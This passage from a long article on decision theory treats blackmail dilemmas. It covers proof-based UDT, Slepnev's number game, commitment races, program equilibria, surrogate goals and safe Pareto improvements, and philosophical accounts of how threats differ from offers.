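This idea is much easier to state than to turn into a procedure. Pearl's graphs show what causes what, and UDT would need a graph that also shows which facts depend on the output of which algorithm. To build such a graph, Soares and Fallenstein explain, the agent would have to recognise its own algorithm in a program written in another language or deliberately disguised. It would also have to know what its choice implies about an opponent who copies it 80 per cent of the time and does the opposite otherwise. FDT takes the graph as given, so it doesn't solve this problem. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out these dependencies from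 observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

### Searching for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein also describe a version of UDT that needs no graph. It uses two programs. A() is the agent, whose output is a policy, and E() is the whole situation, including the agent and the researcher, whose output is the final outcome. The procedure has four steps:

1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst, and list the policies.
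2. Starting with the best outcome, go through the policies in order.
3. For each outcome o and policy π, check whether Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves the statement "if A() = π, then E() = o".
4. Return the first policy for which there is such a proof. If there is none for any outcome, return the first policy on the list.

In retro blackmail, the outcomes are 0, −100 and −150, and the policies are "pay" and "refuse". Soares and Fallenstein leave out the chance to self-modify, since UDT doesn't need it. The search begins with outcome 0 and checks for a proof that paying leads to it. If A() outputs "pay", the researcher's copy of A() does too, so the researcher deploys the virus and the agent loses 100. There is no proof that paying leads to 0.

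Next, the search looks for a proof that refusing leads to 0. If A() outputs "refuse", the researcher's copy does too, so he doesn't deploy the virus and the agent loses nothing. This short argument proves the required statement, so the procedure returns "refuse" without considering the outcomes −100 and −150. The procedure doesn't need to be given the fact that the researcher is running a copy of the agent separately, because E() contains it and the proof uses it.

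Soares and Fallenstein themselves describe several faults in the procedure. Before it can move from one policy to the next, it has to establish that no proof of any length exists, which no ordinary program can do in general. It therefore needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best policy, not to find it in practice.

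The procedure's trouble with chance is harder to excuse. It looks for proofs of definite outcomes, and there may be none if the blackmailer is fallible. Suppose a mechanical blackmailer has an error rate of 0.09 per cent. Paying provably leads to a loss of $1,000, but refusing leads to a loss of either nothing or a million, depending on whether the blackmailer makes an error. The search finds a proof only for paying, so it returns "pay", although refusing has the lower expected loss. The procedure as it stands can't apply the refusal condition, because it doesn't use probabilities.

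The procedure can also find spurious proofs. In logic, "if P, then Q" counts as true whenever P is false. Suppose someone uses the procedure to find the best policy for a simple program that always outputs "refuse". Arithmetic proves that this program doesn't pay, so it also proves that *if* the program pays, the outcome is 0, along with every other statement that begins the same way. The search considers paying first, finds one of these proofs and recommends paying the blackmailer.

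Tsvi Benson-Tilsen showed in 2014 that the procedure avoids this trap when it evaluates itself. If arithmetic could prove that the procedure will not choose some policy, the search would find a vacuous proof that this policy leads to the best outcome. The procedure would then choose that policy, contradicting the first proof. So if arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove that the procedure will not choose a given policy.

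This rescues the answer in retro blackmail. But Soares and Fallenstein think the trouble with simple programs points to a deeper uncertainty about what it means to ask what would happen if a program did something it never does. They wonder how complex a procedure must be before the question makes sense, and whether a rock with a word written on it could count as an agent. A version of the procedure that handled chance would require an answer, because it would use the expected utility of the situation given that A() outputs π, even for policies that A() certainly doesn't output. EDT has the same difficulty with acts of probability zero.

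### What timeless decision theory recommends

The hybrid version of CDT chooses policies but ignores logical dependence, while TDT accounts for logical dependence but updates before it chooses. A TDT agent that has received the researcher's demand takes as given that the virus is out. It knows that his model of it shares its output, but it treats what he did with the model as settled. It loses 100 if it outputs "pay" and 150 if it outputs "refuse", so it pays, and the researcher deploys the virus because he foresees this.

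The same agent does much better in retro blackmail if it gets the chance to rewrite itself before seeing any demand. Its copy will make the same decision about the patch, so accepting is worth 0 and declining is worth −100. The agent accepts, and the researcher leaves it alone. TDT thus succeeds here but fails in the original virus case, while the hybrid does the opposite.

The claim that a TDT agent pays when it receives a demand is inferred from the order of the theory's steps. Paying fits poorly with the standards that Yudkowsky (2010) sets for a good theory in *Timeless Decision Theory*. He calls a dilemma time-invariant if an agent that will take a given action gets the same outcome whenever it decides to take it. He argues that a good procedure shouldn't leave an agent needing to commit itself in advance in such a dilemma. The virus case is time-invariant because the researcher spares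 any agent he expects to refuse, whether it decided years ago or would decide on the day. Yet a TDT agent that expected a demand would want to commit itself beforehand to refusing.

Yudkowsky also objects to decision procedures whose users wish they had a different one, at least when the outcome depends only on what the agent decides, not how it decides. The virus case meets that condition, so his standards favour refusing, while the order of steps leads to paying. In the sections that set out the standards, he applies them to Newcomb's problem and its relatives but not to blackmail, so he doesn't settle which should take priority. His later theory, FDT, removes the conflict because an FDT agent doesn't hold its observation fixed when it considers a different choice.

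### A letter that carries news

The updateless theories refuse for a different reason in evidential blackmail, which uses a potential scandal instead of a virus. Yudkowsky and Soares retell the case with termites and call it XOR blackmail, after "exclusive or", which means that exactly one of two things is true. In their version, there is a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to the agent's house, and the letter asks her for $1,000. As before, the letter comes only if the house is sound and she will pay, or the house has termites and she won't.

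Let t be the probability of termites before any letter arrives. An agent with a policy of paying gets the letter only if her house is sound, and an agent with a policy of refusing gets it only if her house has termites. The policies are worth

EU(pay) = −1,000,000t − 1,000(1 − t)

EU(refuse) = −1,000,000t

The damage is the same in both lines because the policy affects when the letter comes, not whether the house has termites. Paying adds a cost of $1,000 whenever the house is sound. *Cheating Death in Damascus* reaches the same verdict with a slightly different calculation, in which the paying agent loses $1,000 even when her house has termites. But under the letter's rule, she would not receive the letter in that case.

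Refusing is right here however accurate the predictor is, because nothing happens to an agent as a result of refusing. The predictor's mistakes may change how often a payer loses her $1,000, but a refuser only ever loses money to termites. In mechanical blackmail, by contrast, refusing triggers the harm, so an updateless agent should refuse only if the blackmailer almost always predicts refusers correctly.

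An EDT agent also pays, because refusing would prove that she has termites. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two standard defences of EDT against misleading correlations don't help here. According to Ellery Eells's "tickle defence", an agent who knows her own inclinations well enough learns nothing further about the world from her act. But even with perfect self-knowledge, this agent can't tell from her inclinations alone whether she has termites. She also needs the letter, and once she has it, her act is evidence about whether she has them. Under Richard Jeffrey's ratification, an agent chooses an act that still looks best once she supposes that she has settled on it. Paying passes this test, because an agent who is nearly certain that she will pay still regards refusing as proof of termites.

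An EDT agent who chose her policy before the letter came would refuse to pay, because being a payer is then no evidence about the state of her house. Here policy selection alone is enough to correct EDT's mistake of paying.

CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Suppose each has termites, gets the letter and refuses. The FDT agent says that if it had paid, the predictor would have foreseen this and sent no letter. The CDT agent says it would still have received the letter and had termites, and would have lost another $1,000. That could only happen if the predictor had made a mistake, which he never does. The CDT agent's error does no harm here because the termites don't depend on the prediction, but the virus does, and holding the prediction fixed in that case costs a CDT agent $100 million.

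## What if the blackmailer threatens regardless, or commits first?

Refusal protects an agent from the researcher because he checks what it would do before he threatens it. But some blackmailers don't check. One might send the same demand to every trader on a list, and another might hate the agent enough to welcome the crash. A policy of refusing doesn't deter these *unresponsive* blackmailers, who make their threats regardless of what the agent would do. If all blackmailers were like this, a UDT agent would pay, because it would lose $100 million by paying and $150 million by refusing.

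### A mixed population

Usually an agent won't know which kind of blackmailer it will meet. Suppose a share p of blackmailers are unresponsive, the rest are responsive and predict perfectly, and the threats from both kinds look alike. Both kinds threaten an agent that pays, so paying is worth −100. Only the unresponsive ones threaten an agent that refuses, so refusing is worth −150p. Refusing is better when p is below two thirds. This is the refusal condition again, with p as the rate at which refusers receive threats.

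| Share unresponsive | Pay everyone | Refuse everyone | Pay only the unresponsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −100 | −15 | −10 |
| 50% | −100 | −75 | −50 |
| 67% | −100 | −100 | −67 |
| 80% | −100 | −120 | −80 |

The last column requires a way to tell the two kinds apart, which the agent doesn't have yet.

In mechanical blackmail, with its much smaller demand, the threshold is only one unresponsive blackmailer in 1,000.

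Now suppose p is 10 per cent and a refuser receives a threat. A responsive blackmailer would have predicted the refusal and made no threat, so the refuser can infer that this one is unresponsive and that refusing will certainly cost $50 million more than paying.

An updateless agent still refuses. Its policy has a single response to receiving a threat, and responsive blackmailers decide whether to threaten based on that response. If the agent paid because it inferred that its blackmailer would have threatened regardless, the inference would no longer hold, because responsive blackmailers would foresee the payment and send threats too. The agent would then face threats ten times as often. If agents refuse, one in ten loses $150 million, knowing that paying would have cost less, and the other nine lose nothing.

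### A blackmailer who chooses his type

Now suppose the agent can tell the two kinds of blackmailer apart, perhaps because it can read their source code. Paying only the unresponsive ones then looks best. If p is 10 per cent, this policy costs $10 million on average, compared with $15 million for refusing everyone.

But the shares may change, because responsive blackmailers earn nothing from this agent while unresponsive ones earn $100 million. If more than one in 18 responsive blackmailers make themselves unresponsive, the agent would have done better to refuse everyone. If they all do, it loses $100 million every time.

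We can set this out as a game between one blackmailer and one victim. The blackmailer either threatens always or threatens only victims that he predicts will pay. The victim either refuses everyone or pays those who threaten always. The first number in each cell is the blackmailer's payoff and the second is the victim's:

| | Victim refuses everyone | Victim pays those who threaten always |
|---|---|---|
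| **Blackmailer threatens always** | −150, −150 | +100, −100 |
| **Blackmailer threatens only predicted payers** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both cells in the bottom row are zero because the victim refuses a responsive blackmailer under either strategy, and he foresees this.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. In one equilibrium of this game, the blackmailer always threatens and the victim pays. If the blackmailer stopped threatening, he would lose his $100 million, and if the victim stopped paying, it would lose another $50 million. In another equilibrium, the victim refuses everyone and the blackmailer stays responsive. If he began to threaten this victim, he would lose $150 million, and the victim would gain nothing from being willing to pay, because nobody threatens it.

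In other equilibria, the blackmailer stays responsive, and the victim would pay an unresponsive blackmailer with a probability of at most 60 per cent, which is too low for him to profit by threatening.

A game theorist might object that the two sides are not evenly matched. The victim strictly prefers to pay if the blackmailer always threatens, and is indifferent otherwise. So if the victim assigns even a 1 per cent chance to the blackmailer always threatening, and holds that chance fixed, being willing to pay is worth −1 and refusing is worth −1.5. Standard methods for choosing among equilibria would therefore discard refusal, and the blackmailer would win.

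The objection assumes a fixed chance that the blackmailer is the type who always threatens. But a blackmailer who can predict the victim may choose his type in light of its policy, and then the chance depends on that policy. Suppose he becomes the type who always threatens with probability 0.9 if the victim pays and 0.1 if it refuses. Paying is then worth −90 and refusing −15. In general, refusing is better when the second probability is less than two thirds of the first. This has the same form as the refusal condition, but it concerns which type the blackmailer becomes, while the refusal condition concerns whom he threatens.

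The blackmailer can reason about the victim in the same way. If he expects threatening regardless of the victim's policy to succeed more than 60 per cent of the time, he gains on average by committing to it. So each side does well if the other adapts to it. If the victim can see that the blackmailer has already committed to always threatening, its best reply is to pay. If the blackmailer can see that the victim has already committed to refusing, his best reply is to leave it alone. The players are equally rational in both cases, and the payoffs are the same.

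### The Countess and the Baron

*The Blackmail Equation*, a forum post based on a model that Yudkowsky presented at a workshop, describes how a blackmailer could come out ahead. Baron Chastity has had an affair with the Countess of Rectitude and considers threatening to reveal it. If he revealed it, each of them would lose 100 units of utility. If she paid for his silence, she would lose 10 units and he would gain 10.

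The Countess can only pay or not pay. The Baron moves after her, so he can choose a tactic, which fixes what he will do in each case. To evaluate a tactic, he imagines that she correctly foresees it and makes her best reply:

| Baron's tactic | Her best reply | Baron | Countess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet if she pays, reveal if she doesn't | Pay | +10 | −10 |
| Keep quiet whatever she does | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
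| Reveal whatever she does | Don't pay | −100 | −100 |
| Reveal if she pays, keep quiet if she doesn't | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |

He chooses the tactic in the first row, which is ordinary blackmail, and she pays. Revelation would harm him too, but that doesn't deter him because he is certain it won't happen. He could even threaten to burn down his own palace as well, if he could still make the commitment believable. The researcher with the virus, by contrast, fears a refusal.

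The Baron wins because he works out how the Countess would respond to each tactic he could choose, while she takes his tactic as a fixed fact that she can't influence. The post calls his position a superior epistemic vantage, and argues that two agents can't both have it over each other. It also sketches the two players as programs. The Countess's program works out the Baron's tactic, accepts it as fixed and chooses her better option, so she loses because of how she reasons.

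Suppose the roles are reversed, so that she adopts "never pay" and his program accepts that as fixed. Threatening her now brings him −100 and keeping quiet brings him 0, so he keeps quiet. The model shows what the winner needs, but it can't be used to predict who will have it, and the post doesn't explain why he should have the vantage and she shouldn't. The post's author admits that the argument is simplified, and that the two programs could do badly against other opponents or run forever.

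A third person can hold the vantage too. In the post, the Countess's brother, an archduke, threatens to shoot the Baron if he blackmails her. If the Baron takes this as fixed, he gives up his plan. The predictor in Newcomb's problem holds the vantage as well, since he makes his payment depend on what the agent does and the agent can't set a condition in return. An agent that always resisted anyone with the vantage would get rid of blackmailers, but it would also miss out on the million dollars.

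Readers of the post disagreed about what it means to commit first. One wrote that whoever commits first wins, since a later promise never to pay is useless against a Baron who will carry out his threat anyway. Another replied that a program's source code already settles what it will do in every situation, so there is no moment at which it becomes committed, and it can only reveal the strategy it already had. A third offered a definition that avoids this objection, in which one party commits first if the other learns of that commitment before settling on its own response.

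### The better predictor gets one dollar

Being good at prediction can therefore be a handicap. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a game that Vladimir Slepnev described in 2011. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both receive nothing. The agent can simulate the human perfectly. The human can't simulate the agent but knows it is a powerful predictor.

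The human reasons that the agent will predict his number and choose the best reply to it, so he writes 9. The agent simulates him, finds that he writes 9, and writes 1, because any larger number would leave it with nothing.

The procedure that searches for proofs leads directly to this result. The agent can simulate the human completely, so it can prove, without assuming anything about its own output, that he writes 9. It can then prove that writing 1 earns a dollar and that writing any higher number earns nothing. The human's general belief about how UDT agents behave influenced his choice, but that choice is already fixed by the time the agent evaluates its options.

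Any two numbers that add up to 10 form an equilibrium, so the payoffs don't favour 9 and 1 over other divisions, such as 5 and 5. If the human knew that the agent would write 5 against every number above 5, he would do best to write 5. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that more predictive power can harm an agent, and compare the human's ignorance to a first-mover advantage.

The same thing can happen in the virus case. Suppose the agent can simulate the researcher and prove that he will deploy the virus. It can then also prove that paying leads to −100 and refusing leads to −150, so it pays. A researcher who knew only this much about the agent could deploy the virus and count on being paid.

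### Commitment races

If the party that adapts tends to lose, each party has a reason to stop adapting before the other does. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, named this situation a commitment race. Agents in a commitment race want to commit as soon as possible, and may commit so early that the outcome is a disaster for everyone. Kokotajlo has in mind agents that judge actions entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. They threaten others when they expect it to work, and give in when others credibly threaten them.

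His simplest example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away her steering wheel wins, because the other driver can only swerve or crash. If both throw away their wheels before either sees the other do it, they crash.

Kokotajlo adds that committing "first" need not mean committing earlier in time. Each agent gradually learns about the other while making its own choices, and it gives way to the commitments it has learned about so far. Thinking longer usually improves a plan, but in a race to commit it also gives an agent time to discover a reason to give in.

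UDT seems well suited to this problem because a UDT agent needs no separate act of commitment. But *The Commitment Races problem* compares becoming updateless to making a large number of commitments at once. An agent that becomes updateless early settles how it will respond to people it has barely thought about, based on whatever it believes about them at the time.

The commitment game shows how this can fail. Suppose the blackmailer's prior gives an 80 per cent chance that a victim will pay when it faces an unbending threat. Making himself unresponsive is then worth

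0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 150 = 50

so he does it. The victim's prior implies that a policy of refusing lowers the chance of meeting such a blackmailer from 90 per cent to 10 per cent. Refusing is worth −15 by its prior and paying −90, so it refuses. Each has chosen the best policy by its own beliefs. When they meet, the virus goes off and each loses $150 million.

The victim's policy could be to pay if it discovers that this blackmailer committed himself without looking, but a blackmailer who foresees this exception has a reason to commit himself that way. To decide whether to include the exception, the victim must estimate, using only its prior beliefs, how many blackmailers would exploit it and how many it will meet who would have committed without looking anyway. A policy that depends more on what others do avoids more harmful clashes between commitments, but it also invites more exploitation.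 Choosing policies doesn't determine how much a policy should depend on what others do, and two agents with different priors may settle on incompatible policies.

The prior may omit some relevant possibilities. *Open-minded updatelessness* proposes that an agent which becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered should revise its prior to include it, then reassess its commitment. Suppose the victim had never thought of unresponsive blackmailers and had settled on refusal. If it later concludes that it should have expected 80 per cent of blackmailers to be unresponsive, refusing is worth −120 by the revised prior and paying is worth −100, so it switches to paying. Revising the prior corrects the oversight, but it also gives a blackmailer a reason to invent new kinds of threat and draw the victim's attention to them.

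Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem. He writes that he resolved to be updateless when he first learned about updatelessness, and that he is now glad he had no way to bind himself.

A more optimistic post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), at first argued that an agent can easily resist this kind of influence by not simulating the other party until it has committed itself. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The advice protects a victim from being swayed by a blackmailer's commitment, but a blackmailer can follow it too, and if both commit without looking, each may lose 150. The author now claims only that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two commitments from growing into a disaster.

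### Ignoring commitments made to exploit you

The first comment under *The Blackmail Equation* contains a more selective proposal. The Countess would pay a blackmailer who would have threatened her even if she were certain never to pay, unless he had deliberately become that sort of blackmailer or someone else had made him one. She makes this exception because she refuses to reward anyone for acquiring such stubbornness.

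Suppose 10 per cent of blackmailers are naturally unresponsive and the rest will become unresponsive if they profit from it. An agent that pays every unresponsive blackmailer leads all the others to become unresponsive, and loses $100 million. An agent that refuses everyone loses $15 million on average. An agent that follows the Countess's rule loses only $10 million on average, because it pays the naturally unresponsive blackmailers and gives the others nothing to gain by becoming unresponsive.

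However, it requires a good knowledge of history. Suppose a blackmailer who has made himself unresponsive can pass as naturally unresponsive with probability m. He gains 100 if the agent believes him and loses 150 if it doesn't, so the pretence is profitable when m is above 60 per cent. He might also leave himself unchanged and give the virus to someone who really is stubborn. The agent would have to count that as manufactured stubbornness too, and trace who gave the virus to whom.

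In Slepnev's game, an agent following the rule would write 1 if the 9 came from a rock or from someone who knew nothing about the agent. If the human wrote 9 because he expected the agent to yield, the agent would write a larger number and both would get nothing. A human who expected this would ask for less. But the human's belief that UDT agents yield may come from an old rumour, which this agent's actual policy did not affect. Refusing him would then cost the agent a dollar without having discouraged him. It is hard to say whether such a 9 counts as an attempt to exploit the agent.

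The rule also depends on both sides meaning the same thing by exploitation. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies but define bullying by different formulas for dividing the benefits of an agreement. One system objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. The two formulas can recommend different shares, so each system may see a demand that the other considers reasonable as bullying. In his example, they end up in an all-out war.

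### Refusing some of the time

A victim can make threats unprofitable without always refusing to pay. A blackmailer who cares only about his average payoff gains from a threat only if the chance of payment is above 60 per cent. If the victim pays 59 per cent of the time, the blackmailer loses $2.5 million on average, so he has no reason to threaten the victim or to make himself unresponsive.

The benefit comes when an unresponsive blackmailer threatens the agent anyway. It then loses

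0.59 × 100 + 0.41 × 150 = 120.5

on average, where a strict refuser loses 150. If the responsive blackmailers stay away, this policy is worth −120.5p in the mixed population. It beats strict refusal at every p above zero, and it beats paying as long as p is below about 83 per cent, where strict refusal stops being better at 67.

The same method works in Slepnev's game. If the agent answers a 9 with 1 slightly less than five ninths of the time, and otherwise writes a larger number, then writing 9 earns the human slightly less than $5 on average, so he has reason to write 5 instead if he knows how the agent responds.

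A mixed policy depends on good estimates of the blackmailer's payoffs. Suppose the crash would cost him only 100. He then gains by threatening whenever the agent gives in more than half the time, so an agent that pays 59 per cent of the time attracts threats from everyone. It loses 120.5 on average each time, which is worse than always paying. The agent could allow for errors in its estimates by paying less often, but then it would lose more to unresponsive blackmailers. If the blackmailer is as risk-averse as the researcher, the agent could pay more often and still deter him, but it would have to know how cautious he is.

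The agent also needs a source of chance that the blackmailer can't predict. If he can foresee each result, he will threaten the agent exactly when it is going to pay. The agent then loses $100 million in 59 per cent of cases, or $59 million on average, to a blackmailer who would have left a strict refuser alone. If the agent is a program and the blackmailer has its source code, a random number generator written into that code isn't enough.

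### Programs that read each other

The commitments so far have mostly been unconditional, such as "always threaten" and "never pay". If each side can read the other's code, it can make its commitment depend on what the other has committed to.

The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then moves. One such program cooperates if the other is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate. If one player submitted a different program, the other's would defect, and the player who changed would do no better than under mutual defection. Neither player gains by changing, so game theorists call the pair a *program equilibrium*. Cooperation is stable even though each player would do better to defect against any fixed move.

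In the blackmail case, the victim could submit a program that always refuses, and the blackmailer could submit one that threatens every program except that one. Both get 0. The victim can't gain by changing its program, because it would then face a threat and lose at least 100. The blackmailer can't gain by threatening a program that refuses.

Unfortunately, other pairs are just as stable. The blackmailer could submit a program that always threatens, and the victim could submit one that pays only that program. The blackmailer then gains 100 and the victim loses 100. The blackmailer could also submit a program that tosses a coin to decide whether to threaten the expected victim program and always threatens any other. If the victim pays only that program, it loses 50 on average. Changing the odds of the coin gives an equilibrium for any average payment from 0 to 100.

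Reading each other's code lets the two sides rely on an agreement once they have found one, but it doesn't determine which agreement they should choose. If they submit programs from different equilibria, the victim may refuse a program that always threatens, and the virus goes off.

Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves are also fragile, since an extra space in the code would end cooperation. A program that simulates its opponent is more flexible, but if the opponent simulates it in turn, both may run forever. Programs can avoid this loop by searching for proofs about each other's behaviour instead. This removes a technical obstacle but doesn't help choose between a payment of 0 and one of 100.

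Conditional commitments also come too late if one side bound itself before it could read the other. It might help to require a waiting period in which each side publishes a provisional commitment that it can still withdraw. The blackmailer and the victim whose priors clashed would then see the conflict between their commitments in time to avoid it, but each would still want the other to withdraw.

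### Making the crash cheaper

None of these methods settles who should give way, so some researchers have tried to reduce the damage when nobody does. One approach comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which researches conflict between AI systems. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes *safe Pareto improvements* as changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair, and the change need not shift bargaining power from one to another.

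One such change is a *surrogate goal*. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post. Oesterheld later developed the more general and formal idea of safe Pareto improvements.

In the virus case, it might work as follows. The researcher writes a second virus that would destroy $149 million of his own wealth and harm nobody else. The agent arranges in advance to pay as often when threatened with this virus as it would when threatened with the original. The researcher prefers the new virus because it extracts money just as well and costs him $1 million less if the agent refuses. If the agent pays, the results are the same as before. If it refuses, the researcher loses $149 million and the agent loses nothing, whereas with the original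 virus each would have lost $150 million.

The substitute has to hurt the blackmailer almost as much as the original. If he lost nothing by it, he would have no reason to fear a refusal and would threaten agents that hardly ever pay. If he loses 149, the chance of payment he needs to break even falls only from 60 per cent to about 59.8 per cent.

An agent that refuses everyone could gain a lot. If 10 per cent of blackmailers are unresponsive and all of them accept the substitute, that agent's average loss falls from $15 million to zero. An agent that used to pay still pays $100 million, so both outcomes of the commitment game remain.

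However, once a demand backed by the harmless virus arrives, an agent that used to pay will be tempted to refuse, since refusing does it no real harm. If the researcher expects this, he will go back to the original virus. The agent must therefore commit to responding as before, or change what it wants so that it really minds the substitute. An updateless agent might respond as before without a separate commitment, if the whole arrangement has higher expected utility under its prior.

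Finding a suitable change can also be difficult. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, studied safe Pareto improvements that rely on commitments others can verify afterwards. They analysed three settings to see how hard it is to decide whether such an improvement exists. They found efficient algorithms for some versions of the question, but others are NP-hard, which means no known method solves all large cases quickly.

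DiGiovanni's agenda warns that AI systems, or the people overseeing them, might make commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements before anyone has considered them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that the Center held a workshop in February on how AI companies could make the use of safe Pareto improvements more likely. Participants stressed that the concepts still need clarifying, and that researchers should test models for clearly bad behaviour. Surrogate goals in particular may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes its other bargaining commitments. For example, a researcher who has already committed to releasing the original virus can't switch to the harmless one.

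## Can a rule that refuses threats and accepts offers work?

Most people already have a simple rule for these cases, which is to refuse threats and accept good offers. An agent that followed this rule would refuse the researcher with the virus and pay the driver who brought it home from the desert. It wouldn't have to compare policies or guess how many blackmailers commit themselves first, but it would have to tell a threat from an offer when a message arrives.

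Suppose the researcher plants his virus and asks for $100 million to stop it. Now suppose instead that the same virus arose by accident, from a fault in the stock exchange's software, and a stranger who knows how to remove it asks for $100 million. The stranger owns no shares and doesn't care whether the market crashes. In millions of dollars, the agent's results are these:

| | Planted virus | Accidental virus |
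|---|---|---|
| Agent pays after the message | −100 | −100 |
| Agent refuses after the message | −150 | −150 |
| Agent known beforehand to pay | −100 | −100 |
| Agent known beforehand to refuse | 0 | −150 |

Once the message has arrived, the agent's payoffs are the same in both cases. Only the last row differs, because the researcher leaves a known refuser alone, while the accidental virus crashes the market regardless of the agent's reputation. A useful definition must therefore classify the researcher's demand as a threat and the stranger's as an offer.

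The form of words doesn't separate them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out, a conditional threat has the same structure as an ordinary offer, and a robber or a drug company could equally propose "your money or your life". The amount of pressure doesn't separate them either. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, asks whether low-paid work can be coercive, and requires that complying be better than not complying by at least some threshold n:

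u(comply and avoid the harm) − u(don't comply and suffer it) ≥ n

In both virus cases the left side is 50.

### Worse than what?

Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion" shaped most later philosophical work on the subject. In his account, one person coerces another when the first credibly announces a consequence that makes some act less attractive and the second refrains from the act partly to avoid that consequence. An agent that always refuses demands is therefore never coerced, even when it is threatened. A rule for deciding whether to refuse needs the narrower idea of a threat, because that idea applies before the agent has answered.

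Later writers in Nozick's tradition call a proposal a threat if the half of it that the recipient likes less is worse than a *baseline*, the situation the recipient would otherwise have been in. Here that half is "if you don't pay, the market crashes". The researcher's demand is a threat because the agent would normally have had no virus. The stranger's proposal is an offer because the accidental virus was already there before he wrote.

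The rule gives the right answers only with the right baseline. If the baseline is the agent's position just before the message arrived, the virus the researcher planted is already running, so he seems to be offering help. Nozick instead used the "normal or natural or expected course of events". Suppose the researcher has planted a virus every January for ten years, each time after predicting that the agent would pay. The agent now expects a virus every January, so if the baseline is simply what the agent predicts, the eleventh demand counts as an offer. The agent pays again, although the researcher would stop targeting it if it became known for refusing.

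A moral baseline avoids this, because nobody ought to plant viruses. Nozick illustrates the difference with a slave whose owner beats him every day, however he behaves. One day the owner proposes to skip the beating if the slave does some disagreeable task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens but a threat compared with what ought to happen, and most people would agree that the slave acts under coercion.

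But the slave gains nothing by refusing, because the owner would keep beating a slave he knew would refuse. A slave who minds the task less than the beating does better to accept. Nozick's verdict may be right about whether the slave is free, but it makes bad advice when combined with a rule to refuse all threats.

When the two baselines disagree, Nozick uses the one that the recipient prefers. The slave prefers not to be beaten at all. In another of Nozick's cases, a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 also demands that the addict do a disagreeable task. The addict prefers the usual arrangement to getting no drugs, so the demand is a threat. But the addict's preference doesn't show whether the dealer would drop the task for a customer who always refused it. Michael Gorr proposed letting the recipient's preferences decide in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy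 objects that people would prefer free electricity, so on this view a power company that cuts off customers who don't pay would be making threats.

A baseline of rights can count blackmail as an offer when the blackmailer may lawfully do the harm he threatens. *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve* (2012) discusses someone who demands money from a celebrity to keep an embarrassing secret. He may lawfully reveal it, so relative to her rights he is offering to sell his silence. The forum thread *Semi-open thread: blackmail* gives another example. One agent agrees to make another a car for £100, and the contract doesn't specify the colour because black paint costs £1 and green costs £150. Suppose the maker then threatens to use green, which the buyer dislikes, unless he gets another £20. The contract permits green, but a maker who expected a refusal would have no reason to spend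 the extra £149.

Zimmerman rejects moral baselines and asks what the recipient could have had if the proposer had not interfered. If an employer offers starvation wages to people on an island and also stops them from building boats, the baseline is life on the mainland. Likewise, a stranger who found an accidental virus and kept the exchange's engineers from removing it would be making a coercive offer. The stranger's motive doesn't change Zimmerman's baseline, but it does affect whether refusing is the better policy. Refusing is better if he blocked the engineers only because he expected to be paid, but a refuser loses 150 if he would have blocked them anyway out of spite.

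### What the other party would rather do

Nesov, who devised counterfactual mugging, begins the forum post *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* with a definition much like Nozick's. In blackmail, another agent's decision leaves you with two options that are both worse than the "default", and one of them is better for that agent. If the default is worse than both options, you are bargaining. But he asks why the default should matter once a demand has arrived and the default can no longer happen. Without the default as a comparison, he notes, not blowing up your car would look like a charitable gift.

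His readers suggested several replacements. One was to ask what the proposer would prefer to do if the recipient's choice were already fixed. A seller who already had the money would rather keep the goods than deliver them, and a blackmailer who had already been refused would rather not carry out his threat. This classifies the virus cases correctly, since the crash would cost the researcher $150 million, while removing the virus would only take the stranger some effort.

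If blackmail is any threat that would harm the threatener to carry out, then criminal punishment is a form of blackmail, because prisons cost the state money. A thief who refused all blackmail would keep stealing and end up in prison, because the state enforces its laws even against people known to ignore them.

Another suggestion defines blackmail as a threat to push someone below a Schelling point, an outcome that people expect of each other without discussing it. This explains why a demand for $1,000 to save a drowning child seems like blackmail, even though the threat is only to do nothing and let the child drown. But when firefighters strike, the union and the city may both feel blackmailed because they expect different things of each other, and the strike continues if both refuse on principle to give in.

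A third reader would ask what the other party would do if he thought you didn't respond to incentives. If he would save the child for nothing, he is blackmailing you when he asks for $1,000, but if he would walk past, he is proposing a trade. The same test separates the researcher from the stranger. It also shows that a demand isn't an offer just because the situation arose by accident. If the stranger owned many shares and would remove the virus for his own sake, the agent should refuse to pay him.

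But as another reader objected, the test doesn't specify what an agent that ignores incentives does. It might pay every demand out of habit. The natural fix is to ask instead about an agent known to refuse.

### What happens to a known refuser

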